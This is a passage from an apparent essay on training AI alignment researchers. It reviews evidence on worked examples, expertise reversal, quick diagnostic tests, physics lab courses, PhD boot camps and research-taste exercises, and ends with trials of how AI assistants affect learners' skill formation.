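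The harm from too much guidance is also easier to avoid outside a laboratory. In many of these experiments, knowledgeable learners couldn't skip the explanation. A trainee working through a notebook can scroll past it, as long as the course doesn't require everyone to study each solution. Skipping material doesn't help a novice who gets too little guidance.

### Three entrants and two tasks

Programs can't place people by their degrees, because expertise is specific to a subject. Chess masters, for example, spend at least ten years building up a store of patterns, but Sweller notes that they don't acquire clever general strategies for solving problems. Kalyuga defines expertise even more narrowly, as the ability to do a particular type of task fluently, so he says a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding.

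Imagine that a physicist with a doctorate, a software engineer and a recent machine-learning graduate join the same course. Their first task is to find out whether a language model uses the direction that a linear probe has found. One way is to remove that direction from the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. If **x** is the activity and **d** is the direction, the calculation is

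$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}}\,\mathbf{d}$$

In the earlier probe example, the averages were (5, 2) and (3, 2) and the direction was (2, 0). Removing that direction turns both averages into (0, 2), so the probe can no longer separate them.

The physicist has done this calculation many times and calls it projection. She has probably never written a *hook*, a function that changes a model's activity while the model is running, and getting one to work could take her a morning. The engineer has written functions like this for years, but may not remember what the dot in the formula means. The graduate can do both parts, but she may not think to add a control, which is to remove a few random directions as well and check that the model's answers change less. She may have spent her degree trying to raise benchmark scores, which gives little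 practice in testing what caused a result. The physicist would probably think of the control straight away.

In the second task, the trainees decide whether one model is more dangerous than another. Model A gave harmful answers to 12 of 100 prompts, and model B to 20 of another 100. The physicist calculates that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so the models may be equally harmful. But she might not know that a small change in the wording of the prompts, or in how randomly the models choose their words, could change both numbers. The graduate knows this well, but may be used to test sets so large that she has rarely had to think about chance. The engineer is the most likely to look through the logs and notice that some of model B's answers were cut off halfway. If he ran experiments on a website's users in his last job, he may also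 be better than the graduate at calculating the interval.

| Entrant | Removing a direction | Comparing two models |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist | Needs a worked example of a hook | Needs to learn what changes a model's answers |
| Software engineer | Needs the mathematics of projection | May need a worked example of a confidence interval |
| Machine-learning graduate | Needs practice with controls | Needs practice with small samples |

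None of the three should be in a general "advanced" or "beginner" group. A real physicist might have written machine-learning code for years, so even this table would be a poor way to place people. Uneven knowledge across topics could also explain why ARENA's participants disagreed about the morning lectures, because a lecture at one speed will suit some people on one topic and others on the next.

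Two experiments in Kalyuga's review are relevant to the order in which such trainees should learn things. In one, Clarke and colleagues taught mathematics using spreadsheets. Students who were new to spreadsheets learned more mathematics if they learned to use the software first (an effect size of 1.47), while experienced users did slightly better when they learned both together (0.30). There were only 20 students, so the effect sizes mean little, but the result suggests that the physicist should practise writing hooks on something trivial before she uses one to answer a question about a model.

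In the other experiment, Seufert gave students help in connecting a scientific text with its pictures. The help benefited students with moderate knowledge, but those who knew least couldn't use it because they lacked the basic concepts. The engineer could have the same problem. If he has forgotten what a dot product is, a worked solution that starts with one won't help him until he has had a short lesson.

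### Tests of the first step

A course that places people topic by topic needs tests that take only minutes. Kalyuga and Sweller developed one in which learners see a problem briefly and give only their first step towards the solution. In the equation (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*, a beginner who has to isolate *a* might try to subtract *b*. Someone with more practice multiplies by *c*, and a fluent solver writes *a* = *cd* − *b* immediately. People who can correctly skip more steps have more of the method stored in memory.

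In studies of algebra, coordinate geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on these tests correlated at up to 0.92 with scores on conventional tests, and the quick tests took as little as about a fifth of the time. In a second version, the computer shows possible steps and the learner says whether each is correct. Kalyuga (2006), in *Validating a Rapid Verification Method for Cognitive Diagnosis*, tried this with 33 university students. One problem asked how fast a swimmer is moving if a wave carries them towards the beach at 8 metres a second while they swim across it at 3. Students took about three seconds to judge each step. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with a much slower assessment, in which researchers filmed students solving full problems and thinking aloud, and at 0.75 for a set of problems about graphs. Both quick tests took less than a third of the time.

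A correlation of 0.71 means the quick test accounts for about half of the variation in the slower one. That is good enough to choose someone's next exercise, especially if another test follows soon, but not to decide who gets into a program.

The direction-removal task would suit a first-step test. The test could present an activity of (5, 2) and a direction of (2, 0), and the learner would write the first line of the calculation. Someone who subtracts the direction from the activity gets (3, 2), the average for false statements. This turns a typical true statement into a typical false one instead of removing the difference between them, so that learner needs a worked solution. Someone who writes (0, 2) can go straight to the code. A separate item would test the first line of a hook, since the physicist and the engineer would get opposite results on the two items.

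### Experiments that adapted guidance to test results

Kalyuga and Sweller also built quick tests into a computer tutor for algebra. The first test determined how much of each solution a student would see. After each stage, students took another test. Those who passed moved on to problems with fewer steps filled in, and those who failed repeated the stage. The researchers paired each of these students with another who got the same tasks, regardless of what the partner knew. The students whose tasks depended on their own test results gained more, with an effect size of 0.46.

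In a second experiment, the tutor also asked students how difficult they found each task, because someone who gets the right answer with great effort may not be ready to move on. The effect on knowledge was 0.55, and the effect on efficiency, which is performance relative to reported effort, was 0.69. In a third experiment, on the motion problems, adapted teaching took less time and felt easier, but it made no difference whether the tutor used test results alone or combined them with ratings of difficulty.

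These gains are larger than the 0.21 estimated above for a perfect one-off placement. The tutors had an advantage over a single placement because they kept adjusting as students learned. This would be hard to copy in a course run by people, though ARENA could add two or three first-step questions about the next day's topic to its evening form.

Trainees could also choose for themselves, as they do when they decide how soon to open an ARENA solution. Kalyuga reports that experiments on learner control have been inconclusive, with more negative results than positive, because people need some knowledge of a subject to judge what to study next. For the same reason, the self-ratings that ARENA collects at entry are a weak basis for placement. But when Salden and colleagues taught air traffic control, adapting the tasks to the learner had an effect of 0.58, and it made no difference whether the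 computer or the learner chose them. In a small dietetics study, Corbalan and colleagues combined the two approaches by having the computer offer a few suitable tasks and the learner pick one. These learners scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those who had no choice. A teaching assistant could do the same by recommending two exercises at different levels.

Quick tests work best where there is a correct first step. Kalyuga writes in *Managing Cognitive Load in Adaptive ICT-Based Learning* that they have succeeded in well-defined, mostly technical areas but have yet to be shown useful elsewhere. A quick test could not score the first step towards choosing a good research problem, because experienced researchers would disagree about what that step is.

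### How much "high knowledge" learners knew

The word "expert" in this research can mislead anyone planning a program for adults with doctorates, because it can refer to people with only basic knowledge. Reisslein and colleagues sorted their students using a 12-point test. Half of the questions were multiple choice, such as what an electrical current is, and half required a one-step calculation, such as finding the current through a 5-ohm lamp connected to a 9-volt battery. About 60% of the students had studied circuits before. In one experiment Kalyuga reviewed, primary-school pupils counted as relative experts at reading a bus timetable two weeks after first learning how. The apprentices had several weeks of training on a narrow set of tasks.

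Guidance can therefore become unnecessary very quickly. A trainee who needs a complete worked solution for a first probe on Monday may be better off without one by Wednesday, and a course that provides the same amount of help all week will probably give too much by the end. But the experiments provide little evidence about people who have worked in a field for years, and they don't show that experienced researchers need no guidance when they move to an unfamiliar topic. Learners with some knowledge still benefit from help if the material is hard enough. When Lee and colleagues taught pupils how gases behave, adding pictures to the symbols held back the more knowledgeable pupils when only two quantities changed at a time, but helped everyone when all three changed together.

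"Less guidance" also meant something much milder in these experiments than it does to John Wentworth. In Reisslein and colleagues' study, knowledgeable students tried each step of a problem themselves, but the computer showed them the correct answer immediately afterwards. Expertise reversal is a good reason to let knowledgeable trainees attempt an exercise before they see its solution, but it isn't evidence that they would learn from spending a month on a problem with no known solution.

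## Whether either method teaches people to do research

Nearly all the experiments on worked solutions and productive failure taught a known idea with a known answer, such as the standard deviation or the efficiency of a light bulb, and most lasted hours or days. Alignment researchers may spend months on a question whose answer nobody knows. That takes research judgement, which the final tests in those experiments hardly measured. The few comparisons that involved a general research skill slightly favoured teaching it first, but the only skill they covered was changing one factor at a time.

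Some other studies come closer to testing whether either method teaches people to do research. Psychologists have used worked solutions to teach legal reasoning, argument and mathematical proof. Physicists have let students revise their own experiments, and one research group followed several hundred doctoral students for years. All the participants were studying established subjects, so none of these results transfers directly to a software engineer who wants to work on alignment.

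### Worked solutions for proofs, arguments and legal cases

Students can follow a procedure to isolate *a* in an equation, but no procedure guarantees a proof or a sound legal argument, so people rely on rules of thumb that often help. *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content* (Renkl, 2023) reviews attempts to teach such skills by showing learners how someone else approached the task. These attempts bear on whether people can learn judgement by watching others use it.

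The worked solutions for proof run to ten pages or more because they include the thinking that a textbook leaves out. One follows two invented pupils, Nina and Tom, who have measured many parallelograms and found that opposite sides always seem to be equal. Tom thinks this must be true. Nina points out that they may have drawn only the cases where it holds, and that their measurements aren't exact. Thinking aloud throughout, they turn the observation into a precise statement, explore arguments that might support it, and arrange the useful ones into a proof.

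After each part, learners say which stage Nina and Tom have reached and justify their answer. Hilbert and colleagues found in an experiment that these questions improved learning. Learners did worse when they had to fill in blanks in the geometry, although blanks had helped in Stark's experiment. Renkl explains that this kind of worked solution has two subjects, how to prove things and the geometry of parallelograms, and the blanks draw attention to the geometry.

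Studies that taught argument had the same problem. Learners watched two students with opposing views discuss, for example, whether to resettle the lynx in a German forest. The discussions were meant to teach the steps of a good argument, such as giving evidence, considering another theory and answering objections. Learners learned less about arguing when questions directed them to the topic under discussion. Written versions of the dialogues worked as well as videos and took less time.

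An alignment course could apply this to the induction-head tutorial, whose author gives up on GPT-2 and switches to a two-layer model. To teach that decision, the course should ask trainees why he switched and what he would have lost by continuing with GPT-2. A question about the shape of an array would draw their attention to the code instead. Trainees also need to know the code and the model already, because Hilbert and colleagues found that people who knew little about an example's subject learned little about the skill it was meant to teach.

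In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) taught novice and advanced law students to reason about cases. Some students studied worked solutions, some got a description of the general steps to take, some got both, and the rest solved the cases without help. Students learned more from studying worked solutions than from solving the cases.

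This was true even of the advanced students, who already knew significantly more. Expertise reversal would predict a smaller benefit for them, or none. Nievelstein and colleagues had suspected that worked solutions might stay useful longer on less structured tasks, because such tasks take longer to master. Their result also fits the 2025 meta-analysis, which found a weaker reversal in languages and the humanities. If research is similar, a trainee who no longer needs a worked solution for a linear probe may still gain from a detailed account of how another person's project went wrong.

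An earlier experiment suggests that novices also do better on an open-ended task if they first practise with less material to search. Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2011), in *Instructional support for novice law students*, had some students practise on cases with a condensed civil code and others with the complete one. All the students then used the complete code on a test case, and those who had practised with the condensed version did significantly better. A mentor could similarly give a newcomer ten relevant papers, or a choice of five experiments, before asking them to search the whole literature.

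These results are encouraging for worked solutions, but they concern tasks that an examiner can mark. The theorem about parallelograms has a known proof, and a law lecturer can tell a good answer from a bad one. The teaching was also short, and Renkl describes most of these lessons as a start on skills that take much longer to develop. In one study, student teachers learned to spot important events in videos of teaching. They did best when the videos came in short segments with questions after each, but this advantage disappeared when they watched new videos without the segments and questions.

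### Physics laboratories in which students revise their experiments

In a traditional physics laboratory, students follow instructions to confirm something they heard in a lecture. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that such laboratories generally leave students' understanding of the concepts no better and their views of science less like an expert's. It compares three pendulum exercises that all let students make more of the decisions.

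The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The width of the swing does not appear, but a real pendulum takes slightly longer when it swings further. If θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians, then for moderate swings

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

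Increasing the release angle of a pendulum with a two-second swing from 10 to 20 degrees adds about 0.011 seconds to each swing. A student who times one swing with a stopwatch will miss this and conclude that the textbook formula is right. Over 20 swings the difference grows to 0.23 seconds, which a careful student can detect. That student then has to decide whether to distrust the measurement or the textbook.

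*Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015) tested a way of teaching students to make such decisions. About 130 first-year students repeatedly compared two sets of measurements, or their measurements with a model, and decided what to do about the result. Usually they tried to get better data and compared again. Students earned marks for this, and instructors gradually withdrew the instructions. The comparison group was about 130 students who had done the same experiments in the course a year earlier, but without the repeated comparing and revising.

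One of the tools was a ratio that shows how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|A-B|}{\sqrt{\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2}}$$

*A* and *B* are the two measurements, and δ is the uncertainty of each. An alignment trainee could use the ratio to compare the two models that gave harmful answers to 12 and 20 of 100 prompts. The difference is 8 percentage points with an uncertainty of about 5, so the ratio is 1.6. The difference could still be due to chance, but it is large enough that the next step is to improve the measurement. With 400 prompts per model and the same rates, the uncertainty would halve and the ratio would be 3.1, which would be good evidence of a real difference on prompts of that kind.

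By weeks 16 and 17 both groups received the same instructions, with no reminder to compare or revise anything. More than half of the students who had practised the cycle still changed their methods or proposed changes, while almost nobody in the comparison group did. In week 17 the students tested a model that was wrong in a way good data could reveal. More than three-quarters of those who had practised the cycle noticed that the model and their data disagreed, nearly four times the share in the comparison group.

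The effect lasted into the following year. About a third of the students went on to a second-year laboratory with different instructors and experiments, where the instructions for one experiment hinted that the model might need changing. About 40% of those who had practised the cycle correctly explained why the model failed, compared with 10% of the others.

This is probably the best evidence that a course can teach part of research judgement, but it has weaknesses. The researchers compared two yearly cohorts without random assignment, although the cohorts had done equally well on tests of physics concepts. The researchers also counted only what students wrote down, and the practice group had spent months earning marks for writing such things down. However, marks alone are a poor explanation for the second-year results.

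The course doesn't clearly support either side of the debate about guidance, because students began with detailed instructions and a decision tree but had to decide for themselves what to do when a model didn't fit. The course also took time to have an effect. In week 2, when students had the most help, few noticed that a model was wrong, and many said they wanted better data that would agree with the model. Telling alignment trainees once to question a published result may have just as little effect.

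A later study, *Direct Measurement of the Impact of Teaching Experimentation in Physics Labs* (2020), compared laboratories that taught experimentation with others that reinforced the lectures, in groups of 54 and 43 students. According to Physics World, the experimentation laboratories covered half as many physics topics, yet the two groups' exam results did not differ. With groups this small, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations could go undetected, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss in exam performance. Students in the experimentation laboratories also had more positive attitudes to experimental physics.

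Much larger surveys had similar results, though they are less able to show causes. Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes analyzed responses from more than 20,000 students at over 100 institutions and found that labs focused on experimental skills improved critical thinking and views about experiments, compared with labs focused on lecture concepts. *Developing skills vs reinforcing concepts in physics labs* (2016) reports a similar pattern in students' beliefs, but it relied on instructors' own descriptions of their courses. Instructors who choose to teach skills may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

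Physicists also have a common test for this kind of learning. *Quantifying critical thinking* (2019) describes the Physics Lab Inventory of Critical thinking, which assesses how students use data to decide "what to trust and what to do". Alignment has no widely used equivalent. A similar test might give trainees the results of two flawed evaluations and ask which they would believe and what they would run next.

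This evidence doesn't settle how much freedom students should have. The three designers of pendulum exercises had the same main goals for their students and shared a theory of learning. Yet students at Cornell and the University of Washington Bothell get instructions for their experiments and statistics, while students at Tufts decide almost everything. Descamps and colleagues attribute the difference to the designers' expectations of their own students, their secondary goals and the conclusions they drew from the shared theory. The study compares the reasoning behind the designs but doesn't test which one teaches more.

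### Boot camps for new doctoral students

The physics course needed months, but many alignment programs last only weeks. The best-known study of short research training, *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), found no benefit. It followed 294 American doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 institutions for two years. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp or a summer "bridge" program just before or after their first year. Boot camps last from two days to two weeks and bridge programs from four to eight weeks, so ARENA is about as long as a short bridge program.

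The researchers collected a piece of research writing from each student before the doctorate and at the end of each of the first two years, rather than relying on students' opinions of the programs. Two experts scored each piece without knowing who had written it, rating skills such as framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and drawing conclusions from data. The team also counted and checked publications, and asked students about their confidence, their advisors and whether they felt part of a research community.

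Across 115 comparisons, students who had attended these programs did no better than students who had not. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about six significant results. The researchers found two with one set of statistical controls and four with another. All of them favoured students who had not attended, and none survived a correction for the number of comparisons. Students who attended showed no sign of benefiting even in data analysis, programming, experimental design and writing, the skills the programs taught most often.

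The programs may still have had an effect. With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, the margin of error on a single measure is at least 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the comparison could easily miss a small benefit. Students also weren't randomly assigned to the programs. If departments sent the students they were most worried about, a program that helped could appear to have no effect, though adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier research experience didn't change the results.

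The programs also had different aims. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, points out that if some taught statistics and others mainly introduced students to their colleagues, combining them could hide what each did well. Word and the article's contributors run or support short courses themselves, including the Software Carpentry programming workshops. In their own survey data, 77% of 530 former learners said they were more confident with the tools they had been taught. But confidence is a poor substitute for the blind scoring that Feldon and colleagues used, because people are often wrong about how much they have learned.

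Word also points out that the doctoral students who skipped a boot camp still spent the next two years learning the same skills in courses and laboratories. The study therefore measured what a few weeks add to a doctorate. This objection matters more for people who are changing field. A software engineer who doesn't get into ARENA may have no such training, so the course could make a much larger difference to them. But an engineer who completes ARENA and then returns to an unrelated job may lose the skills through lack of practice.

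Two of the explanations Feldon and colleagues offer for their result could apply to alignment courses. The first is that people remember more when they spread out their study. In an experiment by Budé and colleagues, first-year students who took a statistics course over six months understood the material better than students who covered it in eight weeks. TARA covers about a day of ARENA's material each week, so its students may remember more than ARENA's, although nobody has compared the two programs' graduates. Word agrees that spacing helps, but notes that many people can't take a longer course because there are too few teachers or they can't spare the time.

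Their other explanation is that people acquire research skills in a certain order. Some studies suggest that doctoral students improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature to frame a question and state a testable hypothesis. A trainee who spends a week building evaluations before reading enough to know what to test could likewise improve little.

More time may help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* compared a two-year undergraduate program with an accelerated one-year version. Students in the longer program had higher ratings of their research skills and more publications, though the difference in publications is expected because they had twice as long to publish. The groups did not differ significantly in grades at graduation or in how many went on to graduate school.

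### The people who help doctoral students improve

If a few weeks of teaching add little to a doctorate, the laboratory where a student works may matter more. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, studied 336 biology doctoral students over four years and had usable data from 297. Each year two experts scored a piece of each student's writing on 12 research skills, again without knowing who wrote it.

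Only about 35% of the students improved steadily. Roughly half stayed the same or got slightly worse, and the rest declined before recovering. So even several years of real research with an advisor don't reliably improve these skills, at least as they appear in writing. The study didn't measure practical laboratory skills.

The researchers then looked at who took part in activities in each student's laboratory during the second year. Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) joined in the laboratory's discussions. The odds ratio was 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.1. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference unless they took part. Senior doctoral students' participation in discussions also predicted progress between the third and fourth years. Nothing the advisors did predicted improvement.

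An odds ratio of 4.2 means that these students' odds of improving were 4.2 times as high, not that they were more than four times as likely to improve, as the paper says. Suppose 20% of students improve steadily when postdocs stay out of discussions. The odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, which is a probability of 51%, so these students would be about two and a half times as likely to improve, which is still a very large effect.

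A well-run laboratory might attract good students and also have lively discussions, so the result may not be an effect of the postdocs. The researchers tested 78 possible predictors and corrected for this, but estimates that pass such a test still tend to be too high. In the first year, 31% of the writing scores were missing, and in the fourth, up to 57% were. The results for the last year are especially fragile because only 7% of students, about 20 people, made progress by the study's definition.

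The study may also have missed a benefit from advisors joining their laboratory's discussions. If nearly all advisors do so, it has few students without that help for comparison. The interviews suggest that postdocs matter simply because they are around. Students described them giving hands-on instruction, commenting on work and showing what a research career might be like.

An alignment fellowship could easily try this by inviting people a year or two ahead of the fellows to join the fellows' weekly discussions. Cutting mentors' time because of this study would be a mistake, since a fellow who has only three months to work in an unfamiliar field may depend on a mentor far more than a doctoral student does.

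### Exercises for choosing problems and predicting results

The doctoral studies scored how well students framed a hypothesis, but not whether it was worth testing. *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, a page on researcher Issa Rice's wiki, argues that the field expects newcomers to read, join discussions and learn to think "by osmosis". It suggests a list of easy open problems, like those supervisors give first- and second-year doctoral students.

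Neel Nanda published such a list for interpretability in late 2022, with 200 problems. He advises newcomers to spend at most about a month on the basics, then do projects lasting a few days before attempting longer ones. He also recommends first learning the skills that give quick feedback. Code fails within minutes and a badly designed experiment may fail within days, so a beginner can learn from many such mistakes in the time it takes to discover that one research question was uninteresting. Beginners who follow this advice start short open problems after some teaching, but much sooner than they would if they first took a long course of worked solutions.

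Replicating a paper, as ARENA's participants do in their last week, is a compromise between an exercise and research. Trainees can check their work against the published result, but they have to make many decisions that the paper leaves out. They get little practice in choosing a problem, because the problem comes with the paper. They get some practice at this if they go on to test whether the result holds for another model without having been told the answer.

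A quicker exercise is to read a paper's question and method, predict the result, and then check it. Suppose a trainee thinks there is a 70% chance that removing a direction from a model's activations will reduce its accuracy by at least ten points. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If accuracy falls that much, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

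A trainee could predict the results of thirty papers in a few days and get far more feedback than a single project provides. But papers mostly report experiments that worked, so a trainee could score well by always predicting success, and then be far too optimistic about their own ideas. A mentor could reduce this problem by including unpublished experiments that failed.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, thinks research taste is probably harder to develop than technique. In his main exercise, a trainee lists research ideas and an experienced researcher rates each one from 1 to 10. The trainee gets an answer in an hour instead of after months of work, and can ask about the ratings that seem wrong. Wentworth's participants similarly practised predicting what he would say about an idea.

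No one seems to have published a trial of these exercises, or even a test of the same people before and after them. Nanda's fellows may do well later, but he chose them after watching them work, so their success is weak evidence that his advice helps. MATS collects mentors' ratings of its fellows, but those ratings cover a whole fellowship and can't show the effect of one exercise.

In Olah's exercise, a trainee whose ratings move closer to the mentor's may have learned to choose better problems or only to agree with the mentor. Asking two mentors to rate the same list separately would help. If they disagree with each other as much as with the trainee, neither mentor's ratings are a good answer key.

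## Training when an AI assistant can supply every solution

A trainee with an AI assistant can override any mix of open problems and worked solutions that a course chooses. Someone stuck on the induction-head exercise can paste it into a chat window and get working code within seconds. The trainee then has a worked solution to what was an unguided problem, and may never read the solution.

In most experiments on worked solutions, learners could only study the solution, and many then had to solve a similar problem themselves. An AI assistant's solution also completes the trainee's task, so once the tests pass, the trainee can move on without finding out why the code works. This makes passive reading a bigger danger than it is with a printed solution.

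### Answers, hints and explanations

A trainee filling in the gap in the `induction_score` program can ask an assistant for the missing entry and paste in `-(seq_len - 1)`. They can instead ask for a hint, such as which earlier token the head should attend to, and work out the number themselves. Or they can ask for an explanation, such as why an entry of −50 misses the stripe.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen half had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?", but they lost the assistant for the last three problems. In the second experiment, with 585 people analyzed, this group solved 71% of those three problems and the others solved 77%. An earlier version found a gap of 17 points, but it excluded people who solved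 too few practice problems, and anyone with the assistant could easily solve enough.

Participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who reported ignoring it solved 89%. They worked without help, as did the people who never had an assistant, so their much higher score probably reflects existing differences between the groups. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between participants who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

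### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment comparing AI that gives answers with AI that gives hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some without AI.

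Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils with the restricted version solved 127% more practice problems, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that their exam scores only matched those of pupils who had practised alone. Restricting the assistant prevented most of the harm but added no benefit. When pupils have an assistant, a teacher therefore can't use completed exercises to judge how much they have learned.

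### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a day at ARENA. The researchers recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

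Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect was about 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. People with the assistant were about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance. All of them finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it did not.

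The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and, Shen and Tamkin think, learned from fixing them. Programmers at every level of experience scored lower on average with the assistant, so even long programming experience didn't protect people who were new to the library.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns:

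| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

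The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and they fixed their own errors. Two people scored much higher after asking about code the assistant had written. Asking such questions is a good way to study a worked solution, but two people are too few to justify recommending it. Programmers who are more curious may also ask more questions and learn more from any method.

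The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure whether the gap lasts. The assistant was a 2024 model that only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that write code with little prompting, because some participants seemed to benefit from thinking about how to word a question.

### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Other trials found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the advantage was 0.21, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the first result, since students with AI broke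 the test's rules more often. Nobody broke them in the second session.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who only had it write for them, perhaps seven people, handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison group's. A week later, without AI, they had no advantage. Both groups spent about the same time studying, but at home, or in a course that lets people move on when their code works, a student might use the assistant to finish early instead of to learn more.

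Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier studies and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so AI doesn't generally prevent learning. But many of the systems studied had built-in limits or prompts, unlike the assistant a programmer would normally use.

*Coach not crutch* (2025) provides the clearest support for using AI as a source of worked solutions. Lira, Rogers and colleagues taught 2,238 people five principles of clear writing, then had some practise on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. These people typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but the letters they wrote without AI the next day were 0.41 standard deviations better. In a later experiment, people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved as much as people who practised with it.

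This is another case of the worked-example effect. Learners heard the rules, saw them applied, then wrote a new letter. The effect may not carry over fully to programming exercises, where ARENA's trainees can get feedback by running tests. People who practised writing letters alone got no feedback and did no better than people who didn't practise. The raters also scored letters on the same five principles the tool applied. When other raters chose whom to interview, the advantage was small, 54% against 50%.

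### Trials with lawyers and consultants

Alignment trainees are adults, and many have years of professional experience. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which students who used AI to summarise a set of legal sources did better than a comparison group on a later analysis without AI. Midwest Frontier AI reports that about 100 second- and third-year students took part and that the comparison group also used AI, but only to edit its final work. One of the researchers wrote on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that the team had predicted the opposite. He thinks AI helped the students understand the sources. Since the later analysis drew on those sources, the result doesn't show that the students became better at reasoning about new cases.

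Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants learning data science, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. ChatGPT and training in how to use it improved the consultants' work on tasks outside their expertise, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Drafts written with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher after 90 days, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. Experienced lawyers who had worked with the assistant did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who hadn't. Lawyers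 with under seven years' experience showed no average gain.

Perhaps experienced lawyers learned more because they could judge the assistant's drafts. The same explanation fits Seufert's students, who needed some basic concepts before they could use help with a scientific text. But the evidence about junior lawyers is very limited. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 of them took the unaided test, including seven in the comparison group. The margin of error is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors might have gained as much as their seniors. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and 42 of the 133 lawyers didn't complete it.

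### Rules and advice about assistants

The simplest rule for a course is to ban AI during exercises, but people may not follow it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Alignment trainees compete for places and want to learn, so they would probably comply more often than paid online participants, but a course can't assume that everyone will.

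A course can also allow assistants and guide how people use them. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned such guidance, and in four of them it improved later test scores. Students who used Bastani's tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used ordinary GPT-4. Requiring students to take notes raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, and a set sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78. Written advice alone raised scores by 0.22 in one experiment. In another, it stopped some students from pasting in whole questions but didn't improve their exam results.

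Researchers could test the choice more directly by varying whether an assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and then testing the same people without it, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes.

### Which skills are still worth teaching

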